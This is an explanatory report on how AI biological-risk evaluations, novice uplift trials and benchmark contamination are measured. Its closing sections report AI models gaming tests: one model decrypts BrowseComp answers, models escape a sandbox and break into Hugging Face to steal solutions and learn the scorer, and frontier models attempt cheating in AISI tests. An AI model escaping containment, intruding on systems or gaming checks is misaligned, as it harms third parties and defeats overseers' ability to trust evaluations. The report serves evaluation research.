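AI models can then apply the guide, as they do for AISI. Reflection used a jury of three models and counted an answer as correct if most of them accepted it. But all three were also among the 13 models being compared. A majority vote limits the effect of a model marking its own answers leniently, though having people mark a sample of the answers would have been a better safeguard.

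The bacterial framework relies on people throughout. In the pilot, 15 specialists rated 942 answers. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related field, while others knew about biodefence or about the covert operations of terrorists and states. They scored each answer on five scales:

- accuracy, from 0 to 10
- completeness, from 0 to 10
- novelty, from 0 to 5
- how likely a user would be to accept the answer, from 0 to 100
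- danger to the public, from 0 to 10

Scoring accuracy, completeness and danger separately shows differences that a single score would hide. The model's answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger, so much of what it wrote was true but not enough to act on.

The experts did not always agree. Ackerman and colleagues took the median rating for each answer, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and recalculated the median. They report that this changed the medians by less than 2%. But when experts are rating danger, the one who disagrees may be the one worth listening to. If three experts rate an answer 2, 2 and 8, discarding the 8 leaves the median at 2. The third expert may have made a mistake, or may be the only one who knows the organism well. The pilot could easily have had answers with only one such expert, because the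 software assigned answers to experts at random and each answer got only about three to six ratings. The team mentions an alternative, the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's ratings and reconsider their own, but it takes more time and money.

Reflection had a similar problem in a small study. Twenty people without scientific training each drafted a plan for a dangerous laboratory task. Outside specialists helped write a marking guide with 14 weighted criteria, and left out several important ones so that the guide could not serve as instructions. One expert marked every plan. Most scored zero, and a single plan earned about 85% of its group's points. Having a second expert mark that plan would have taken little effort and shown how much the comparison between the two models depended on one person's judgement.

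### Letting experts explore

Because a fixed test leaves no room to follow up on an interesting answer, OpenAI also uses what it calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited a panel of specialists to bring their own biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave detailed, step-by-step help and where it only summarised.

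Red teaming aims to break a particular safeguard. In probing, the expert judges whether the model's help is any good, with no refusal to overcome. The two can give opposite results, since a model might be easy to trick but unable to give much useful help.

SecureBio did similar work on GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of combined laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions. In one exchange, the model received a set of samples and a research aim and proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. Only someone who knew about the study could have made that comparison. The testers also noticed that the model sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of the answer anyway, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

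The weak point of probing is that experts have to imagine being novices. They may overlook a step they do without thinking, or underestimate a beginner's persistence. They may also know little about how people use the models. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the VCT, almost all expected large gains from a model that good, but none used language models in their work at the time.

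Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements either. OpenAI's third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

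### Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

Psychometricians call this question construct validity. The construct is the quality a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as skill in virology, and the score is only evidence of it. Validity applies to a particular interpretation of the score. The same VCT result may be good evidence that a model can troubleshoot an experiment but poor evidence that a beginner using the model could grow a virus.

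Mental health shows why the construct needs careful definition. OpenAI takes advice on the subject from a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. If clinicians like these designed a test of whether a chatbot responds well to people who may be at risk of suicide, they would probably test separately whether it notices indirect signs of distress, asks about immediate danger, avoids encouraging hopeless or false beliefs, and helps the person reach someone who can help. They would also want the test to include long conversations, because people may not disclose suicidal thoughts in their first message. An engineer might instead count how many replies include a crisis line number, but a chatbot could get full marks by adding the number to every message, even if it ignored what the person had written.

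The clinicians would then need to check that they mark consistently. Suppose two of them judge the same 100 replies, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 80. Two people who each accepted 80% of replies at random would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the clinicians should work out whether their instructions are unclear or whether they disagree about good care. Unclear instructions can be rewritten, but the designers should report a disagreement about care, because averaging the marks would hide it.

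One way to check a test's validity is to ask whether its questions cover all of the ability it is meant to measure. The VCT covers troubleshooting advice but cannot test whether anyone has the manual skill to follow it. Another way is to look for things that affect the score but are unrelated to that ability. Reflection found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the software treat a clear choice as missing. Refusals are a more serious problem. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so a low raw score would have been almost useless as a measure of its knowledge.

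Evaluators can also compare how different tests rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should produce more similar rankings than tests of different abilities. Beam came first of 13 models on the pathogen test, joint third on the text-only VCT, eighth in general molecular biology, and eleventh at an agent task in designing DNA fragments. This suggests that the tests do not all measure the same thing, although only one percentage point separated the top five models on the pathogen test. However, METR observes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects, which would happen if the tests mostly measured a model's general ability. The most direct evidence of what a test measures would be that its scores predict what people achieve with the model in a laboratory.

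Social scientists draw attention to how people react to being measured. A school judged by exam results may teach to the exam, and a developer that needs a good safety score may train its model for the test. In October 2026, Stanford AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* workshop brought psychometricians, economists and policy researchers together with machine-learning researchers. Its topics included this kind of strategic behaviour, testing agents whose later actions depend on earlier ones, and measuring constructs that change over time.

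### Judging what a score means for risk

Epoch AI examined developers' model reports for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. METR thinks benchmark results alone can no longer rule out danger, because models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

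The bacterial framework is meant to turn expert ratings into a judgement about risk, and its results depend heavily on the threshold the experts choose. Under a cautious rule, an answer is worrying if it scores at least 6 out of 10 either for danger or for both accuracy and completeness, and 47.6% of the pilot answers met that standard. Under a strict rule, an answer must score at least 8 on all three, and only 1.0% did. (The breakdown by category gives at least 75.9% for every category under the cautious rule, which is impossible if the total is 47.6%. The total fits the separate ratings better.) Ackerman and colleagues gave the model an overall grade of B+ or A−, depending on the threshold, and judged the risk to be relatively low. A government that feared even a few good answers could disagree on the basis of the same ratings.

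The people best placed to interpret such results often have ties to the developers. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio and its AI team, describe licensing tests to several frontier developers, carrying out evaluation projects with them, and supplying data to help them remove dangerous biology from their models' training. This work gives SecureBio practical knowledge that an academic without such ties would lack, but it also means the group helps make some models safer and then tests models from the same companies. Its leaders openly acknowledge the limits of their tests and call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question.

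Expert opinion alone cannot settle whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In a 2025 trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. According to METR, the result surprised most domain experts, and several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk.

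## Do expert-written tests predict what people can do with a model?

In a question from the Virology Capabilities Test, a virologist has already noticed that an experiment went wrong, worked out which details matter, and described them in the right terms. A beginner has to do all of this before a model can help, then judge whether its answer is right and carry it out by hand, and the test measures none of these skills.

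Some of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Written instructions also need adapting to each laboratory because the water, equipment and local expertise differ from those in the original laboratory, according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Small risks also add up over a long job. If one mistake ruins the result, a person with a 90% chance of getting each step right will finish a ten-step job only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

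Newer benchmarks have the same limit. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan a common kind of DNA work, but acknowledges that it does not directly measure whether using the models improves results in the lab. An uplift study comes closer because it measures what people achieve with a model.

### How Active Site designed its trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The laboratory was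 fully equipped, but participants had no written procedures or teacher, and their list of supplies included irrelevant items.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to use only the internet, using a procedure that others could audit. If participants had chosen their own group, the most confident might have picked AI, and their confidence could have explained any difference in results.

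The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The trial therefore measured what access to AI adds to access to the internet.

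Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Researchers who choose an outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever comparison looks best. If they make 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 46% chance of finding a statistically significant difference even when none exists (1 − 0.95¹²).

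After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before learning who had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour either group.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over.

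### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If AI had made no difference, a random split would still have put four or more of these nine people in the AI group about 76% of the time (the trial's P value of 0.759).

So few people succeeded that one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group would have put AI ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

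The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group, or about 14 and 31 people, but the tasks proved much harder than its pilot work had suggested. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes for a statistically significant result, and the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The result is still strong evidence against the large effect the team had planned for.

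The single tasks give more information because more people completed them. The numbers of people below follow from the percentages that Active Site published.

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
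| Measuring an amount of RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That result needs some caution because the team compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and because leaving out people who stopped attending can unbalance groups that random assignment had made comparable.

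Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which turns the data and some starting assumptions into probabilities for the size of the effect. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. The best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, but the other models they tried gave similar overall estimates.

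A further analysis measured how far each person got, because someone who fails at the last step has learned more than someone who never starts. The probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks after the first. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps by the paper's count, or 16 of 17 by Active Site's summary. These counts are less decisive than they sound, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so a few extra people who start well can put a group ahead at almost every step.

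### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The participants sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture, which can be the easiest way for a beginner to ask what has gone wrong. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

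YouTube's popularity suggests that beginners needed to see the work done. Bad advice was also a problem, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). For this paper, staff of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that could be done entirely on a computer, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them.

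The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29 (41%).

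The higher figure may overstate the participants' practical skills, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials failed before their manual skill could determine the outcome. Better models could prevent many of those failures even if nobody's manual skill improved.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. In a trial of this size, those rates would have meant about nine successes versus 21.

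| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, which fits the worry that specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But their two median forecasts imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists seem to have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI, though this reading is tentative because there were only 17 of them.

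The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A null result based on so few completions justifies a change of about that size, but it doesn't justify concluding that the danger has gone away.

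### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of work done entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Adjusted for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

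In the study, novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without it, which is a large gain. The study's headline claim is that they were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats that figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rather than their accuracy.

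On the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22%. Novices with AI also outscored experts on two of the other three question sets with expert scores. The physical trial, however, found no clear gain in completing laboratory work. On the written tests, a model alone often scored higher than novices with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself and novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices were sometimes making the models' answers worse.

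The groups were small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding task each. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary that compares this study with Active Site's, calls both studies randomised controlled trials. But the ten people alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but a fixed order guards less well against effects such as practice. A few participants also found questions from two public sets online.

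Several differences between the studies could explain their results. Participants in the computer study could succeed by accepting what the model wrote, while those in the laboratory had to turn its answers into physical work. The computer study also averaged scores over many questions, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome gave no credit to a person who completed two of the three core tasks. More capable AI is an unlikely explanation, because most participants in both studies had access to much the same models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professional scientists report a similar contrast. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

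One exception in the computer study was a long virology problem, on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which is no clear difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helps most with finding information, which the paper made unnecessary. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this problem, so the explanation remains a guess.

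*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. They tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it.

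A final difference of one person gives almost no information about the size of the effect. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The observations were more useful than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A benchmark of written questions would probably never have revealed that problem.

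In their pilot study, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few or no people can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves no room to detect a gain. Active Site's experience shows that a task can also be too hard. If nearly everyone fails in both groups, a trial can detect only a very large effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which reduces this problem by recording useful results from everyone.

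### Are beginners the right people to study?

Some critics of novice trials argue that people with partial training are more dangerous than novices because they know what to ask, can spot a wrong answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, included trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that users with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices. If so, people with training will benefit from each new model first, and trials on novices will give a late warning.

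The argument for testing novices is that they vastly outnumber experts. Lack of skill has kept most people from attempting this kind of work, so a model that removed that barrier would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Novices are also easier to study. A doctoral student and a professor may both count as experts, but their skills are so different that randomly dividing a small sample of experts could easily produce groups of unequal skill.

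One solution is for each expert to do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of the experts using AI first. Researchers can then compare each person's results with and without AI. However, it is difficult to find two equally hard tasks where doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other. The METR researcher who helped run Active Site's trial says that studying teams attempting new research is even harder, because success is difficult to define and the work needs stricter oversight.

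The existing trial can't show who gains most, because nearly all its participants were close to beginners. It found no sign that the effect on cell culture depended on earlier biology experience. Active Site has suggested repeating the method with PhD students, which would be a sensible next step because they can already handle the equipment and might need only better advice.

### Can a trial keep up with the models?

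Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to two of them before it ended, but did most of their work with models already available in June 2025. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with AI today.

The best clue about newer models is a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. They expect that a trial with newer models could show a larger effect. These findings concern the quality of the models' advice, which people would still have to follow successfully in the lab.

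The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to outpace such short-term forecasts. The forecasters also said that if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

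METR's researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Each trial would test whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do with a model. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. Developers would also need to have those safeguards ready beforehand, because they take months to build and refine.

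The Los Alamos team suggests using large trials to find exactly where people get stuck or AI misleads them, then turning those points into benchmark tests that researchers can run on any new model. The choice of DNA pieces in Active Site's trial is a good candidate for such a test, since the answer is easy to check and many participants got it wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, presents a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data, partly because earlier benchmarks may have missed the ambiguity of everyday results. This benchmark still tests the model alone rather than a beginner using it.

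### Does a trial under- or overstate the real effect?

A trial may understate what AI can do for a determined person. Active Site's participants had four hours of training with AI and eight weeks for the tasks, which they could work on only during sessions. Someone with a strong motive might spend a year learning to use the models well. Other people may also build tools that make a model more useful to beginners. The trial measured the combined effect of what the models knew and how well novices could use them, so it can't show how much people would gain with more practice.

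Other features of the design could make participants look more capable than they would be elsewhere. They received a working laboratory and supplies, they did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish, and the DNA task was simpler than usual. The internet group also could not ask other people for help, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI if advice from a friend or a forum can replace some of what AI provides. METR's researcher thinks the direction of the overall error is not yet known and wants future studies to investigate it. Policymakers would do better to read the results alongside other evidence than to treat them as a worst case.

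### Who is needed to run one?

The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it intensively for more than a year. Biologists had to design tasks that were safe but realistic, and laboratory staff had to supervise beginners without teaching them. Statisticians handled the random assignment and the analysis. Ethics and biosafety boards reviewed the plans, while specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design and on whether the results were safe to publish. METR's researcher says the main shortage is of skilled people rather than money, especially people who can organise such a trial.

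Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped design and run the study, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of its three funders. Two of the funders each had a representative on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues report that no funder had authority over the design. The companies could benefit from a finding that their models add little risk, but the team registered its main outcome in advance, kept the assessors blind and published its analysis code, which makes the results hard to manipulate. These measures offer less protection against bias in the choice of tasks, and different tasks could have produced a larger or smaller effect.

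## What happens to a test once its questions are public?

Evaluators can rely on benchmarks between slow, expensive trials only if models have not seen the questions before. Once a question is public, a model may learn the answer in training or find it online during the test. Evaluators call this contamination. It makes a score misleading because nobody can tell whether the model worked out an answer or repeated one.

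Contamination can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. It inflates scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, and it can hide weaknesses in tests of safeguards. For example, if a developer trains its model to refuse 200 published requests, a perfect score on those requests is poor evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

### How models get hold of the answers

Most simply, the questions and answers can end up in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, so the solutions were online from the start. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details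 of the task. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

This knowledge probably raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting name that the problem never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included that name and the software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark.

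Developers often filter training data by looking for runs of text that match a test question, but a reworded copy escapes this filter. A question might ask how many 12-seat vans a school needs for 130 pupils, while the copy asks how many 12-egg boxes a farmer needs for 130 eggs. A model that has learned to solve one can solve the other. Developers may accidentally create such copies when they use AI models to write synthetic training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that discussions and fragments of solutions can remain in the data after a developer removes the questions.

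In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a small model whose developers publish that data. They found at least one reworded copy of every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. They then tried the filters that several developers have described, along with some standard alternatives, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

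In one experiment, researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. At a more realistic rate of four copies per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not rise, which suggests that the model had learned to answer a particular style of question. This inference is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, which may have been too hard to show an improvement.

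Filtering the training data does not help if an agent can search the web during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical and biological questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have widely copied, one agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions. It got about 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% when its searches returned links to likely benchmark sources but it opened no page with the question or answer. Widely copied questions could also be easier, which may explain part of the difference.

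Wang and colleagues say that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The largest effect was on a set of 149 questions, but the agent found explicit answers to only three of them. Those three could add at most two percentage points to its score, so the rest of the increase would have to come from less direct clues or chance.

Writing new questions does not fully solve this problem, because someone may post the answers before the test takes place. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its records of tests that use challenges from past hacking competitions. It found that GPT-5 had succeeded by looking up a published solution in three cases, and o3 in one. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left an answer in a file on the test machine, where agents found it.

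### Canary strings, encryption and private questions

A canary string is a long, unique code placed in a test's files so that developers can remove every document containing it from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks have included the same code.

Canary strings work only if developers choose to use them and people copy the string whenever they copy a question. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string or a similar one, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, took Gemini's reproduction of the string as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model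 can learn it without seeing any test questions.

Google chooses to remove text that contains benchmark questions rather than filter by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this method is stronger because it catches copies that have lost the string. The post argues that it is weaker because it misses related material that a canary would have caught. Developers would do better to use both methods, as the commenter would also prefer, since each catches text the other misses.

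Authors can also encrypt the answers, which stops web crawlers from collecting them in readable form. But anyone running the test needs the key, and if the authors publish the key with the code, an agent that can read code can use it too. A gated download, which requires people to log in or accept conditions, keeps most crawlers from collecting the test until someone with access posts a copy elsewhere.

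A held-out set is a group of questions that evaluators never publish. This gives better protection, but testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so evaluators rely on contracts and promises not to store the questions. Even if no one at the company sees a question, the reported result will be too high if the developer tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score. For example, if 20 versions each have a 70% chance of getting any of 100 private questions right, the best version will typically score about 78% by luck.

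Limiting internet access helps stop models from searching for answers. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will run coding tests fully offline and let agents in cyber tests install software and visit only approved sites. However, real attackers can use the whole internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 found the answers to BrowseComp

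BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Its answers were encrypted, but the key was in the public code. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark in a multi-agent setting, where the model could direct other agents to search.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes what happened on two of the questions. The model began with ordinary searches, and in one case used about 30 million tokens on sources in twelve languages. After hundreds of failures, it inferred that such an oddly specific question might come from a test. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, and found the key. It could not read the first encrypted file it found, so it got another copy from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. It then checked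 one answer with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

The model tried the same approach on 16 more questions and failed, sometimes because a site required a login. In four cases it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the benchmark, and it never gave a usable reply.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's score after improving its software for detecting cheating. The new check found 11 questions in the multi-agent run that the model had answered using benchmark material, including the two for which it had identified the test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model got eight of the 11 right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the loss of three correct answers lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, which would have been too harsh on a model that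 could find most of the answers legitimately. Anthropic made a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 82.62% to 82.07%.

These changes are too small to affect most comparisons between models. But many safety tests have far fewer questions. On a test with 40 tasks, three wrongly credited answers would add 7.5 percentage points to a model's score.

Anthropic did not class the behaviour as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid benchmark material. Evaluators can remove that ambiguity by stating the rules in the task, as CAISI now does, and failing any attempt that breaks them.

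### The break-in at Hugging Face

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym as a public benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off its usual protections against misuse to bring out their full ability.

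The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions, and broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the models obtained solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July.

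The agents sought more than the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

Evaluators therefore have to protect answers and scoring rules from the model they are testing, as well as from web crawlers and human thieves. They should keep few copies and store them on a system the machine running the test cannot reach. They can send the model's final answer to that system for marking. After a break-in, evaluators should assume the answers have leaked and replace the affected questions.

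If a test's answer is a long random code, the evaluator can store a hash of it, a kind of digital fingerprint, instead of the readable answer. The scorer then checks whether the submitted answer produces the same hash. Recovering the code from the hash would take far too many guesses. This does not work for an answer such as "Canberra", because an agent could hash the names of all the world's capitals and see which one matches.

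Models regularly try to cheat, though rarely on the scale of this incident. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts any forbidden or unintended shortcut as cheating, so these figures cover more than looking for answers. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but CAISI cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Until researchers resolve this, evaluators should check the records of weaker models as carefully as those of stronger ones.

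### What a gap between public and private scores means

Suppose an evaluator writes 500 questions, publishes 400 and keeps 100 private. A year later, a new model scores 82% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones. The 12-point gap could be due to contamination or to chance.

The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or 1.9 points, for the public score and √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100), or 4.6 points, for the private score. The two sets contain different questions, so the evaluator cannot compare answers question by question. The standard error of the gap is √(1.9² + 4.6²), or about 5.0 points, and its 95% confidence interval is 12 ± 9.7, or roughly 2 to 22 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the interval is too wide to show whether any inflation of the public score is small or large.

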